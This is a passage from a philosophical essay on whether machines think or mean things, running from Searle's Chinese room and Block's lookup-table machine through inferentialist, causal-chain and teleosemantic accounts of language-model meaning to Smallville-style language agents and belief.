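To the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, Searle replied that the two are nothing alike. The English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. But this describes what the man knows about the Chinese characters, and Searle's critics deny that it describes the subsystem. Searle answered that their only reason for believing in a subsystem that understands Chinese is that the program gives the right answers, and whether that is enough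 was the original question. He added that by the same reasoning his stomach might understand things, since we can describe digestion as information processing. The functionalist can reject the stomach, like Putnam's rock, because its parts don't influence one another in the right way. But this doesn't show that the Chinese subsystem understands anything. The story shows convincingly that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but it leaves open whether something else does.

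The *robot reply* is more important for Sellars. It proposes putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera and moving limbs, so that its symbols have something like entry and exit transitions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this reply with causal theories of reference, such as Fodor's. Searle first pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that handling symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some he gives out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this. He can't see what is in front of the robot and doesn't intend to move its limbs. He concluded that the robot has no thoughts at all.

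The concession limits what the original room can show. Sellars never held that internal transitions are enough to give a word like "hamburger" its meaning, so he can agree with Searle that the room lacks most of that word's function. Only the robot version challenges him, but the man in it does the work of one component, and nobody expects a single component of Ann's brain to know that she is reaching for a cube.

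The philosopher William Lycan made a similar point about Ned Block's earlier example of an army of people controlling a robot. A molecule-sized observer inside someone's sensory cortex would see molecules bouncing about and might find it absurd that they had anything to do with an experience. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block replied that this doesn't help when one man does all the work, because there is no crowd to distract us from the whole. But he agreed that our intuitions about such cases are too easy to manipulate to settle anything on their own.

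### Milk, sugar and thought

Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine, but he denied that anything thinks just because it runs a certain program. In his view, brains produce aboutness through their *causal powers*, much as mammals produce milk, and simulating a brain on a computer no more produces aboutness than simulating lactation produces milk. He thought Martians made of different stuff might have the same powers as our brains, and he considered this a question for science, like whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll.

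Searle took the same view of a program that simulates every neuron of a Chinese speaker. He imagined the man working a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the speaker's brain. The man looks up which taps to turn, and the right answers come out at the end. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. The pipes copy the pattern of the brain's activity, but in his view they lack whatever enables the brain to produce thoughts.

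A functionalist can answer that some simulations are real instances of what they simulate. A simulated game of chess is a game of chess, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. The question is whether thinking is more like chess or more like rain, and the comparison with milk assumes that it is like rain. We can also test whether a liquid is milk without knowing how it was made, but we have no test for aboutness that ignores both what a system does and how it is organised.

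Zenon Pylyshyn, a Canadian cognitive scientist, raised another difficulty in a commentary published with Searle's paper. Suppose surgeons replace your neurons one by one with chips that respond to their inputs exactly as the neurons did. You would presumably go on talking as you do now, but if the chips lack the brain's special powers, at some point you would stop meaning anything by your words. Searle could accept this, but he could not say when it would happen, because he didn't identify the property of neurons that matters. This makes his positive view hard to test, though it may still be true, since people knew that plants grow long before they knew about photosynthesis.

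Another common objection is that we know other people's minds only through their behaviour, so we should judge computers the same way. Searle replied that his question was what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person and we knew nothing else about it, we could reasonably suppose that it had thoughts, but he thought we should change our minds on learning that a formal program controlled it. He also accepted that brains run any number of programs, so running a program can't by itself show that something doesn't think. It would have to be the wrong kind of program, and Block described one that is hard to defend as thinking.

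### A table of conversations

Block was writing about the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Some people based a definition of intelligence on this test, meaning the possession of thought or reason rather than cleverness. The version Block considered strongest defines intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks.

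His imagined machine has this capacity. A team of programmers lists every hour-long typed conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible, whatever the other party types. To keep the replies consistent, they might decide to answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When you type a remark, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second remark. When you reply, it finds the conversations that begin with all three remarks and types the fourth remark from one of them. It repeats this until the hour is up.

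We can illustrate the size of the table with some round numbers, which are not Block's. Suppose that you and the machine take five turns each, that every turn is ten words long, and that there are 10,000 words to choose from. The conversation has 100 words, so the number of possible strings is:

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

Most of these strings are gibberish on both sides, and the programmers can leave them out. But they have to allow for anything you might type, including gibberish, and your fifty words alone can form 10,000⁵⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, different sequences. So even if they store only one reply at each point, as they do in another version of the machine, they need 10²⁰⁰ branches, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block discusses an objection based on an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation.

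Nobody could build such a machine with ordinary matter. Block replied that this is irrelevant if the definition is meant to capture what intelligence is, because a single conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. He claimed that the machine is a counterexample because it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it types out a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compared it with a man who appears to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is really copying each one's moves against the other. He thought the machine's basic defect was that it only looks things up, not that it copies, so it would be just as unintelligent if the same table had arisen by cosmic accident.

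*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence. An obvious weakness is that the machine can't discuss this morning's news unless the programmers predicted it. Block answered that an intelligent castaway couldn't discuss the news either. A better test would be to ask about something in front of the machine, such as how many fingers you are holding up. Block also had a version of the machine for this test. If a robot's sensors deliver digital signals, it can receive only finitely many different sequences of signals in a given time, so the programmers could in principle list a suitable response to each.

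The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued to Block that the definition could also be saved by requiring an intelligent system to avoid searching through an exploding number of possibilities. This would exclude the lookup table. But the requirement concerns how the system produces its replies, so anyone who adds it has accepted Block's main point that the right behaviour is not enough for intelligence.

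Block's conclusion is much weaker than Searle's. Block claimed that at least one way of producing intelligent behaviour doesn't involve intelligence, and he left room for Martians who think by very different processes from ours. He also believed that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, even if little people inside them manipulate the symbols, because intelligence depends on how a system's states cause one another.

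Most functionalists can welcome this. Block had noted in *Troubles with Functionalism* that they already complained that behaviourists attribute minds to things that don't have them. Lewis's definitions, for example, require distinct states with the right causal connections, and the lookup table need not have such states.

### Parroting and thinking out loud

The machine seems to be a bigger problem for Sellars, whose account of thinking starts from speech. Sellars distinguished thinking out loud from parroting by how utterances cohere with one another and with the context. But the machine's remarks cohere with one another as well as a person's do, and in the robot version they also fit its surroundings. So if coherence is just a pattern in the output, the machine is thinking out loud by Sellars's criterion.

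But coherence can also mean that utterances depend on one another. Suppose Ann comes to believe that Venice is in Spain. She will probably buy a Spanish phrasebook, and she will answer many other questions differently. If someone changes a single stored remark so that the machine types "Venice is in Spain", the rest of its lookup table stays the same, so the machine may still recommend an Italian phrasebook.

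Sellars's theory supports this second reading, because Ann gets from "Venice is sinking" to "Some Italian city is sinking" by an internal transition. The machine may type these sentences in the same order, but it produces the second by matching the whole conversation so far against its table and copying what comes next, rather than by deriving it from the first. A German speaker who has learnt to use "und" can join sentences that nobody has joined before, whereas the table needs a separate entry for each case.

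Sellars also described how a child starts by making noises that sound like "This is a book". He wrote that we may call these noises words, but "only by courtesy and anticipation". The child begins to *say* things when she gets the hang of how her utterances function in the language. Sellars called this a kind of know-how and distinguished it from the ability to define words as a dictionary writer does. Block's machine could contain excellent definitions and still lack this know-how.

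Jones's theory of thoughts has the same requirement, since it explains intelligent speech by inner episodes that lead to one another. If Jones applied the theory to Block's machine and then looked inside, he would find that he was wrong about the machine. So a functional classification of thoughts must consider internal organisation as well as the pattern of inputs and outputs. Sellars's theory already does this for silent thoughts, but he doesn't make it explicit in his remarks on parroting.

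The man in Searle's room fails the test for a different reason. His Chinese has no connection with his other thoughts or with what he does. If someone passes him a note in Chinese warning that the building is on fire, he looks up the characters, passes out a note urging everyone to leave, and stays at his desk. Sellars can therefore agree that he isn't thinking out loud in Chinese. In the robot version, however, the same message could make the robot leave the building.

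| Case | Do the sentences fit together? | Do they depend on one another inside? | Are they tied to perception and action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parrot | No | No | Hardly |
| Block's typed machine | Yes | No | No |
| Block's robot | Yes | No | Yes |
| Searle's room | Yes | Perhaps, depending on the program | No |
| Searle's robot | Yes | Perhaps, depending on the program | Yes |

If the program in Searle's robot has the right organisation, and the robot can learn and accept correction as speakers do, Sellars has no good reason to deny that the robot thinks, though Searle would still deny it.

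### Where aboutness starts

Ann has a shopping list with "eggs" written on it. The marks are about eggs only because people use and interpret them that way. Philosophers call this *derived intentionality*. *Original intentionality*, as Bourget and Mendelovici define it, doesn't depend on any other case of aboutness. Searle held that whatever aboutness computers seem to have is in the minds of the people who program and use them. On his view, a computer's output is like Ann's list.

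A functionalist can accept this for the list but not for every machine. If a state of a robot tracks a table and steers the robot round it, it does so whether or not anyone interprets the state. Engineers may have designed the robot to work this way, but that doesn't make the state's aboutness derived. Block similarly remarks that our intelligence would be no less our own if our parents had produced it with enormous skill.

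Dennett took the more radical view that all intentionality, including ours, is derived. On the version Kriegel discusses, a state is about something if it is useful to interpret it that way. But an interpretation is itself about something, so it needs a further interpretation, and so on without end. Kriegel argues that the series has to stop with states that are about things without needing an interpreter, and that conscious states are the only natural candidates.

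This is one argument for *phenomenal intentionality*, the view that original aboutness comes from what it is like to be in a conscious state. Terence Horgan and John Tienson defended it in 2002, and Mendelovici has developed it in detail. Kriegel supports it with another thought experiment, in which you are watching pictures of red apples on a screen while your brain is connected to a machine that can swap your experiences of red and green. Sometimes the operator replaces the picture with one of a green apple, and sometimes she leaves the picture alone and swaps your experiences instead. You can't tell which she has done, because either way it looks to you as if the apple has changed. Kriegel concludes that your experience is directed at the world by its nature.

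Kriegel also argues that a genuine representation must be able to represent something *to* someone. If you consciously see a rabbit, your experience represents the rabbit to you. Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain can respond to things they say they can't see. If one of them detects a rabbit in this way, Kriegel accepts that her state represents the rabbit but denies that it represents the rabbit to her. He concludes that only conscious states can represent things to someone without help from other states.

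The functionalist can answer all three arguments. The series of interpretations could stop with states that have their aboutness because of their function, so the threat of a regress doesn't favour an account based on consciousness. The apple experiment shows how the world appears to someone who already has a working visual system, but not what makes her experience about the world. If the woman who can't consciously see the rabbit still points at it correctly, she is in some sense using the representation herself. Kriegel can reply that he means a different sense, but then he needs a further reason to think that original aboutness requires conscious representing.

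This dispute is independent of the one over whether aboutness is a relation. Kriegel and Mendelovici hold that conscious aboutness is not a relation, for reasons covered in the discussion of the planet Vulcan. But one can also identify original aboutness with consciousness and take consciousness to be a relation to abstract contents, as the character Abstractus is inclined to do in Bourget and Mendelovici's dialogue. If original aboutness has to be conscious, a robot that isn't conscious has none on either view. So giving up the relational analysis doesn't by itself make it easier for machines to think.

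The view also does not exclude all machines, because some of them might be conscious. Someone who believes that the right functional organisation produces consciousness can accept phenomenal intentionality and still think a robot could have original thoughts. Others deny that understanding requires consciousness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out, they can hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness.

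Even on Kriegel's view, a robot without consciousness might have more in common with us than Searle's comparison suggests. While Ann is asleep, she still believes that her bank closes at five. Kriegel holds that unconscious states like this one are about things only derivatively, roughly because it would be useful for a conscious interpreter to treat them as being about those things. The robot's states could be about things in the same way that most of Ann's beliefs are at any given moment.

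## A language model trained only on text

Searle's room and Block's lookup machine exist only in thought experiments, but anyone can use a large language model. Early ones, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, learnt from text alone. Most leading models now take images as well, but text-only models are still a useful case because they show how much of a word's function remains without perception or action.

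Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how such a model works. It splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a vector, which is a long list of numbers. It then repeatedly adjusts each vector based on the other tokens, so that "bank" gets one vector in a passage about rivers and another in a passage about loans. From these vectors it computes a probability for each possible next token. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token in a text somebody wrote, and slightly changes the numbers inside the model, called weights, to make that token more probable. After training on an enormous amount of text, the model can write by choosing a probable token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers usually train it further on sample conversations and on people's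 rankings of its answers.

Training a model to predict tokens doesn't mean that it does nothing else, just as natural selection doesn't mean that birds do nothing but reproduce. The model isn't a lookup table either. Millière and Buckner report that language models memorise some passages, but can memorise only a limited amount and also write text that appears nowhere in their training data. So they must have some general way of getting from one sentence to another, which Block's machine lacked.

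### What is left of "red"

A text-only model makes many internal transitions, the one of Sellars's three kinds that goes from sentence to sentence. If you tell it that a car is scarlet, it will treat the car as red. If you tell it that a ball is red all over, it usually won't describe the ball as green.

Some of the model's outputs only complete familiar phrases. It draws no conclusion when it writes "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". But Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 study that found a mechanism inside language models for syllogisms on any subject. Other information in the model could override this mechanism when a valid conclusion was hard to believe. People make the same kind of mistake, so it is hardly a reason to deny that the model makes inferences.

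A text-only model has no entries from perception, because it receives only tokens and never responds to a red thing. If Ann types "My tomato is red", she has made the move from seeing to saying, and the model continues from her sentence. Its training connects it to tomatoes indirectly. People wrote that tomatoes are red because they had seen them, and if tomatoes had been blue, people would have written that they were blue, and the model would now write that too. So what it writes depends on what tomatoes in general are like, but not on the tomato in Ann's hand unless she describes it.

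The exits to action are missing too. The model can write "Stop, the light is red", but Ann has to press the brake.

A word doesn't need a direct entry. Someone blind from birth can't see that a light is red, but she can ask a friend, and wait at the kerb if he says it is. We would normally count her "red"s as •red•s. But she has entries and exits for many other words, and her use of "red" is connected with them. She can recognise a tomato by touch, for example, or hear the traffic and step off the kerb. None of the text-only model's words has a direct entry or exit, so its "red" has no such connections.

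Since Sellars let functions match to a greater or lesser degree, we can call the model's "red" a partial •red•. A translator who turns its output into German should certainly write "rot". Somebody who wants to know the colour of a particular tomato can't use the model's "red" as a report. How much is missing varies from word to word:

| Expression | What its job involves | What a text-only model has |
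|---|---|---|
| "and" | Moves between sentences | Nearly all of it |
| "Aristotle" | Inferences, and a link to Aristotle through earlier speakers | The inferences, and the link if training can pass it on |
| "red" | Inferences, entries and exits | The inferences |
| "that cube" | Keeping track of one cube by looking and moving | At most a link to an earlier phrase, such as "a red cube" |

### A fit with inferentialism

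Brandom developed Sellars's ideas into *inferentialism*, the view that what we say gets its meaning from its place in our practice of giving and asking for reasons. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) argues that this view suits language models better than theories that explain meaning by truth conditions.

Arai and Tsugawa point out that nobody gives a language model rules of logic. It learns inferences such as the one from "A is an apple" to "A is a fruit" directly from the way people write, without a hidden premise about apples, just as Sellars thought people do. Inferentialists also explain words like "it" by linking them to earlier words rather than to things. In "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", they show that BERT, an early language model, links "it" strongly to "that" and "pig".

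Arai and Tsugawa also use language models to answer Fodor and Lepore's objection about brown cows. A model learns "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" by the same process, and nothing in its training marks the first as true by meaning and the second as a claim about cows. They take this to support Quine's view that no clean line separates truths of meaning from truths of fact. But Fodor and Lepore could accept this description of the model and reply that we should expect it of something that has no meanings to distinguish from facts.

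A more serious difficulty is that text-only models fit a version of inferentialism that Brandom rejects. He distinguishes *hyper-inferentialism*, which considers only inferences between sentences, from the *strong inferentialism* he accepts, which also considers the circumstances in which we say something, including what we perceive, and what follows from saying it. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge in a footnote that text-only models may fit hyper-inferentialism but not strong inferentialism, and say this poses no problem for their analysis. But it seems to be a problem if the aim is to show that such models mean things in the way inferentialists say we do. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly concludes that even inferentialism has to ground meanings in some interaction with the world.

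Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended text-only models in 2022 by pointing to expressions such as "perpetual motion machine", which are meaningful although they refer to nothing. Their meaning comes from their relations to other concepts, and text contains a great deal of evidence about those relations. This is a good point about some words. But even though nobody ever perceived the planet Vulcan, our word "Vulcan" may still have an advantage over a model's, because astronomers connected it with words like "spot" and "Sun", which they used to report what they saw. As Millière and Buckner note, Block's own version of the theory that meaning comes from conceptual relations also included sensory inputs and behavioural outputs.

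### Names and chains of communication

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. You could look up one string of characters, find another, and look that up too, without ever learning what any of them stood for. He called this the *symbol grounding problem*. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) restates it for language models. A model's vectors are less arbitrary than dictionary entries, because words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors, but these similarities only reflect how words are related to one another.

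Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds of grounding: a representation's connection with what it refers to, with the senses, with other words, with stored knowledge and with a conversational partner's understanding. They take the first to be the central problem, and they deny that solving it requires senses.

The philosopher Saul Kripke's theory of names, published in the 1970s, suggests why senses might not be necessary. Someone names a baby, the people who were there pass the name on, and it eventually reaches people who have never met the bearer. You can refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano even if your only belief about him is false, because the chain of speakers leads back to him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that language models can join such chains. Models are trained on text that people have already used to refer to things, not just on a set of shapes.

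Kripke added the condition that when you pick up a name, you have to intend to use it for the same thing as the person you got it from. If you like the sound of "Napoleon" and give the name to your pet aardvark, you have started a new chain. It is doubtful whether a language model has any such intention. According to Millière and Buckner, Steffen Koch replied in 2025 that the model's design takes the place of the intention, because developers build models to continue the patterns of use in their training data, and this keeps a name referring to its bearer.

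*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that this misdescribes the training, which uses texts only as data about which words tend to follow which. Somebody could similarly count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the philosophers meant. The article proposes instead that a model's sentences can be true or false because its designers intended it to produce true answers and succeeded. A thermostat has no intentions, but when it displays "70.3 F", the display is true or false because its designers made it to show the temperature.

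The comparison with counting seems unfair. The count would be the same if the books were about something else, but a model's sentences about Peano depend in detail on what people have written about Peano. The thermostat also has a sensor, which a text-only model lacks. The designers' intention gives the thermostat's display a subject because the display also responds to the temperature of the room. The general intention that a model should write truths doesn't determine which of the many men called Tom Jones a particular sentence is about. The article suggests that a model in effect treats names as descriptions, but this brings back the problem that Kripke's theory solved. If most of the descriptions a model attached to "Peano" were true of another mathematician, the model would be referring to the wrong man.

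*The Varieties of Reference* (1982), by the British philosopher Gareth Evans, offers a more promising way to classify the model. It distinguishes the *producers* of a naming practice, who deal with the bearer of the name and can recognise it, from the *consumers*, who only pass on what the producers have made known. Venetians are producers for the name "Venice". We are all now consumers for "Aristotle", and we still succeed in talking about him. A text-only model would be a consumer for every name it uses. Evans required speakers to intend to take part in the practice, so we would have to drop or weaken that condition. If we do, the model's "Venice" refers to Venice, but only because people who have been there established the use of the name.

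Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that reference can pass down a chain, but argues that this doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee argues that the model also needs a *referential profile*, a pattern of descriptions, distinctions and possible corrections that is tied to a name and that different contexts activate. Training turns the traces of these patterns in our language into relations between vectors. Rhee concludes only that models may have a derivative kind of reference that depends on human practice.

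This is a fair limit on the whole approach. If the argument from chains succeeds, it shows that a model's *words* are about Venice, but not that anything inside the model is a thought about Venice. Ann's shopping list is likewise about eggs, and nobody concludes that the paper is thinking about them.

### What training selects for

*Teleosemantics* applies more directly to inner states. These theories hold that a state is about whatever it has the function of carrying information about, and that it gets this function from a history of selection. When a frog snaps at a speck of dirt, some state in its brain misrepresents the dirt as a fly. The state can be wrong because the mechanism that produces it evolved to help frogs catch flies.

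Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this test to language models. A model's states carry information about the world indirectly, because the world shaped what people wrote and that writing shaped the model. The history of selection is harder to establish. Basic training favours whatever helps to predict the next token, which seems to give the model's states the function of keeping track of words. Patrick Butlin drew a sceptical conclusion from this in 2021. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that later training on people's judgements can favour internal states because they help to produce accurate answers, and accuracy depends on how things are in the world. They conclude that some text-only models have states that are about things outside language, but they do not claim that these models understand anything.

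It may seem odd that such a short final stage of training makes all the difference, since models already write fluently about Venice before it and get most of their abilities from the earlier stage. A defender can reply that functions often depend on small additions. A stone in a field has no function, but it acquires one, without changing, when a farmer picks it out to hold a gate open.

Another worry is that the final stage of training may give the model's states the function of satisfying readers rather than tracking Venice. The people who rank a model's answers prefer the ones that *seem* accurate to them, so if they are wrong about Venice, training will favour states that produce the same mistake. The frog raises the same problem, since evolution might have selected for catching flies or for snapping at small dark moving things. We can reply that only real flies kept the frog's ancestors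 alive. The same reply for the model would be that its answers succeed in the long run only if they are true, which holds for questions that somebody checks but is much less clear for the rest.

Ruth Millikan's theory of language, also a form of teleosemantics, requires less. She holds that words survive because speakers and hearers both benefit from using them in certain ways, and that each new use gets its function from this history. If an ant happens to trace the word "Venice" in the sand, the mark has no such history. A language model writes "Venice" because of how people have used the word, so its uses seem to belong to the same family as theirs. The theory doesn't require a mental state to accompany each use. This again supports the claim that the model's words have meanings but leaves open whether it has thoughts.

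### Bats and intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject all of this with a short argument:

1. What someone produces on an occasion has a meaning only if they have suitable intentions.
2. Language models have no such intentions.
3. So what language models produce has no meaning.

To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Her remark still seems false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. They argue that the point is general, because any set of marks could belong to countless possible languages. Even when a word has only one meaning in English, something about the speaker must determine that she is speaking English.

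These intentions need not be conscious or deliberate. It is enough that Sita has two concepts, one for each kind of bat, and that the animal concept leads her to say what she does.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that a language model has nothing similar. Tokens often don't coincide with meaningful words. The token for "bat" has the same vector whichever kind of bat a text is about. The same sort of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it marks its vectors as standing for language. If you ask Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers the trains, while a model calculates which tokens are likely to follow.

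The point about "bat" is true only of the vector a token starts with. As a model processes a passage, it adjusts that vector to the context, so "bank" can end up with different vectors in different contexts. A model asked whether any mammals can fly may well answer "bats" because of an internal state associated with the animal rather than with cricket. If an implicit intention requires no more than such a state, the second premise is doubtful.

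Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that we could still interpret the later vectors in endlessly many ways. That is true, but we could say the same of the activity in Sita's brain if we ignored its connections to everything else. Presumably her concept is about the animals because she applies it when she sees them, or because she got it from people who do. So the argument about intentions depends on the missing entries, or on the chains of communication.

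They also deny that a model's "and" means *and*, even if the model moves between sentences just as we do. An electrical switch whose output is on only when both inputs are on can follow the same pattern without meaning anything. They argue that a word has to join meaningful statements to mean *and*. Sellars could agree, since an •and• joins sentences, which have functions of their own. The entry for "and" in the table above is therefore less secure than it looks, because if the model's other words have only part of their functions, so do the sentences that its "and" joins.

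Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models seem to make sense because we pretend a competent speaker wrote the text and give it the meaning that makes it most useful to us. They call this *ersatz meaning* and accept that we can learn from it.

One of their thought experiments separates the theories better than the argument about intentions does. Suppose people had written exactly the same texts in what they call English*, a language with the grammar of English but wildly different word meanings. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights and write the same sentences. So nothing in the model itself could make its "red" mean red instead of whatever "red" means in English*.

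Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the English* case to argue against the idea that models, like photocopiers, preserve the meaning of what goes into them. But a photocopier would also behave the same way if the book on the glass were in English*, and they agree that its copies have a meaning. They could reply that a copier reproduces a text somebody wrote, while a model writes new ones. If so, the reason to doubt that the model's text has meaning is that the text is new, not that the model would have behaved the same way if trained on English*.

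English* is not a problem for theories that explain reference by causal chains or selection. Models trained on the two languages could be identical inside and still refer to different things, as Oscar and his double on Twin Earth do. On a strict functional test, the case shows why the entries and exits matter, because they are where speakers of English and English* would behave differently. Relational theories can be easier for a text-only model to satisfy than functionalist ones, although functionalists have a reputation for being more generous to machines. A causal history or a history of selection may be enough to relate a model's words or inner states to tomatoes, even though the model can't respond to one. A functionalist who requires the full functional role of "red" has to say that the model falls short, but one who accepts a partial match need not.

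### Maps inside the model

The argument so far has concerned a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers have also studied the vectors inside models trained on text, to see whether they are arranged the way things in the world are.

In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested this for colour. Using 330 standard colour chips, they compared how several text-trained models arranged colour words with how people would arrange the colours by visual similarity. The two arrangements matched to a significant degree, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. The models had never received an image, so they must have learned this structure from how people write about colours.

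In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark did something similar for places and dates. They gave the names of tens of thousands of places to models from Meta's Llama 2 family and recorded the resulting vectors. Then they trained a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates latitude and longitude from a vector. For the largest model, the probe accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in the coordinates of places not used in its training. Probes for dates, such as the years in which historical figures died, also did well. But when the researchers left a whole country out of the training, the probe located places in that country much less accurately, though still better than chance. The model seems to contain a good deal of geographical information, but the probe's accuracy depends partly on the coordinates used to train it.

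A successful probe shows only that a model's internal state contains the information. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change that state and see whether the output changes to match. Millière and Buckner's example is Othello-GPT, a small model from 2023 that learnt only from written records of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could recover from its vectors which pieces were on which squares. When researchers altered the vectors so that one square appeared to hold the other player's piece, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board.

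These models are now old, and later findings are more mixed. Studies from 2024, which Millière and Buckner also report, suggest that Othello-GPT relies on a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict, rather than one consistent picture of the board. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a similar network on simulated orbits of planets instead of text. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces between the bodies, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the law that fitted them best varied from one sample of solar systems to another. A network can therefore predict orbits very well without having a single law that covers every case, like the one that let Le Verrier infer an unseen planet from a small discrepancy. Millière and Buckner call it controversial whether language models in everyday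 use exploit structures that match the real world.

The Othello experiment shows more than a correlation, because changing the model's internal representation of the board changed the moves it predicted. The colour and geography results mainly show a match between the models' representations and the relations among colours or places. But a match doesn't settle what a representation refers to, just as it didn't for the marks "A" and "C". Othello has the same rules on a mirror-image board, so a vector that matches one corner matches its reflection equally well. We connect the vector with one particular corner because we know how the people who wrote down the games labelled the squares.

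Sellars's robot pictures the world by adding to its record as it moves around, but a text-only model's map stays as it was when training ended, apart from what users type. It is more like the maps of the eighteenth-century French mapmaker Jean-Baptiste d'Anville, who drew Africa and China from other people's reports. He is said to have hardly ever left Paris, yet his maps were still maps of Africa and China. But he knew from walking around Paris what it is for a river to run north of a street, and he could have taken a map on a journey and corrected it.

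### Adding pictures

Models that take images learn partly from captioned pictures. In one common method, which Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, the model learns to match captions with pictures, and ends up giving similar vectors to a photograph of a tomato and the words "a ripe tomato".

On their view, adding images changes less than one would expect. A text-only model may already have states with the right kind of function, and a model with images may lack them if its training only rewards matching pictures with words. If aboutness is a functional classification, adding images changes a great deal. If you send a model with images a photograph of your tomato and ask what colour it is, the model can answer "red" because of the tomato and not because of anything you wrote. Arai and Tsugawa therefore allow that models with images may fit the strong inferentialism that Brandom accepts.

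This is still less than people do when they report a colour. In Sellars's example, John works in a tie shop that has just installed electric lighting. He tells a customer that a tie is green, but when the customer takes him outside, he sees that it is blue. After a few such mistakes, he learns to say that the tie *looks* green in the shop. Sellars concluded that you don't have the concept of a colour unless you know something about the conditions in which you can tell colours by looking. A model with images may have learnt from text how lighting affects colours, and may mention it when a photograph has a yellow tint. That brings its "red" closer to a •red•, but the model still depends on someone else to move the object into daylight.

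## A software agent that states a plan and carries it out

A language model by itself only continues a text. Developers can build a larger program around it that keeps records, prompts the model for the next action and carries it out. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, call such a program a *language agent*. They argue that it has beliefs and desires according to most theories of what these are.

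### A party in Smallville

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled with language agents in 2023. The agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, which is long out of date, but the design is easy to follow because the agents' records are in plain English.

Each agent starts with a short description of its job, relationships and goals. One agent's description includes the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party. We can follow that goal from a stored sentence to an action:

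1. The program stores the goal as a sentence.
2. As the agent moves around the town, the program adds sentences about what is happening nearby to a file called the *memory stream*.
3. The model rates how important these memories are, and the program picks out the ones that bear on the agent's situation. From time to time it also asks the model for general conclusions about the agent's values and relationships, and stores those too.
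4. The program gives the model the goal and the selected memories and asks for a plan for the day. The plan goes into the memory stream, and the program can revise it if something unexpected happens.
5. When the plan calls for an invitation and another resident is nearby, the model writes what the agent says, and the program passes it on.

The agent invited other residents, asked them what they would like to do at the party and changed the arrangements to suit them. Park and colleagues reported that five of the twelve agents it invited came. When they questioned the other seven, three said they had been busy, and four said they were interested but had not planned to go.

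Smallville's agents perceive and act only by exchanging text with a simulation. Other language agents use tools to search the web or run other programs. One called Voyager plays the computer game Minecraft. When it makes a new object, it stores the instructions that worked and can use them later as a single step in a longer plan.

Ann's diary may also contain the words "Party on 14 February", and nobody thinks the diary is planning a party. But the words in the diary have no effect until Ann reads them, whereas the program uses the agent's sentence without anyone's help. If we changed the date in the agent's file, the agent would presumably start telling people the new date.

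That makes the sentence a cause of what the agent does, but it could still be a prediction and not a plan. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described the difference in 1957. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the shopper has "butter" on his list and comes home with margarine, he has bought the wrong thing, and changing the list won't fix that. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the detective's list is wrong. The party agent's sentence works like the shopper's list, because the program makes the agent's actions fit the sentence. The program also rewrites the day's plan when something gets in the way, but people revise their plans too.

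### What would make it a belief

*Dispositionalism* is the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act, and perhaps to think and feel, in certain ways. In 1984 Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire in terms of each other. You want something if you are disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if your beliefs were true. You believe something if you are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if that belief and your others were true. The party agent fits this description well, since its conversations would tend to produce a successful party if the sentences in its memory stream were true. The four agents who said they were interested but made no plan to go had at most part of the disposition that goes with wanting to be there.

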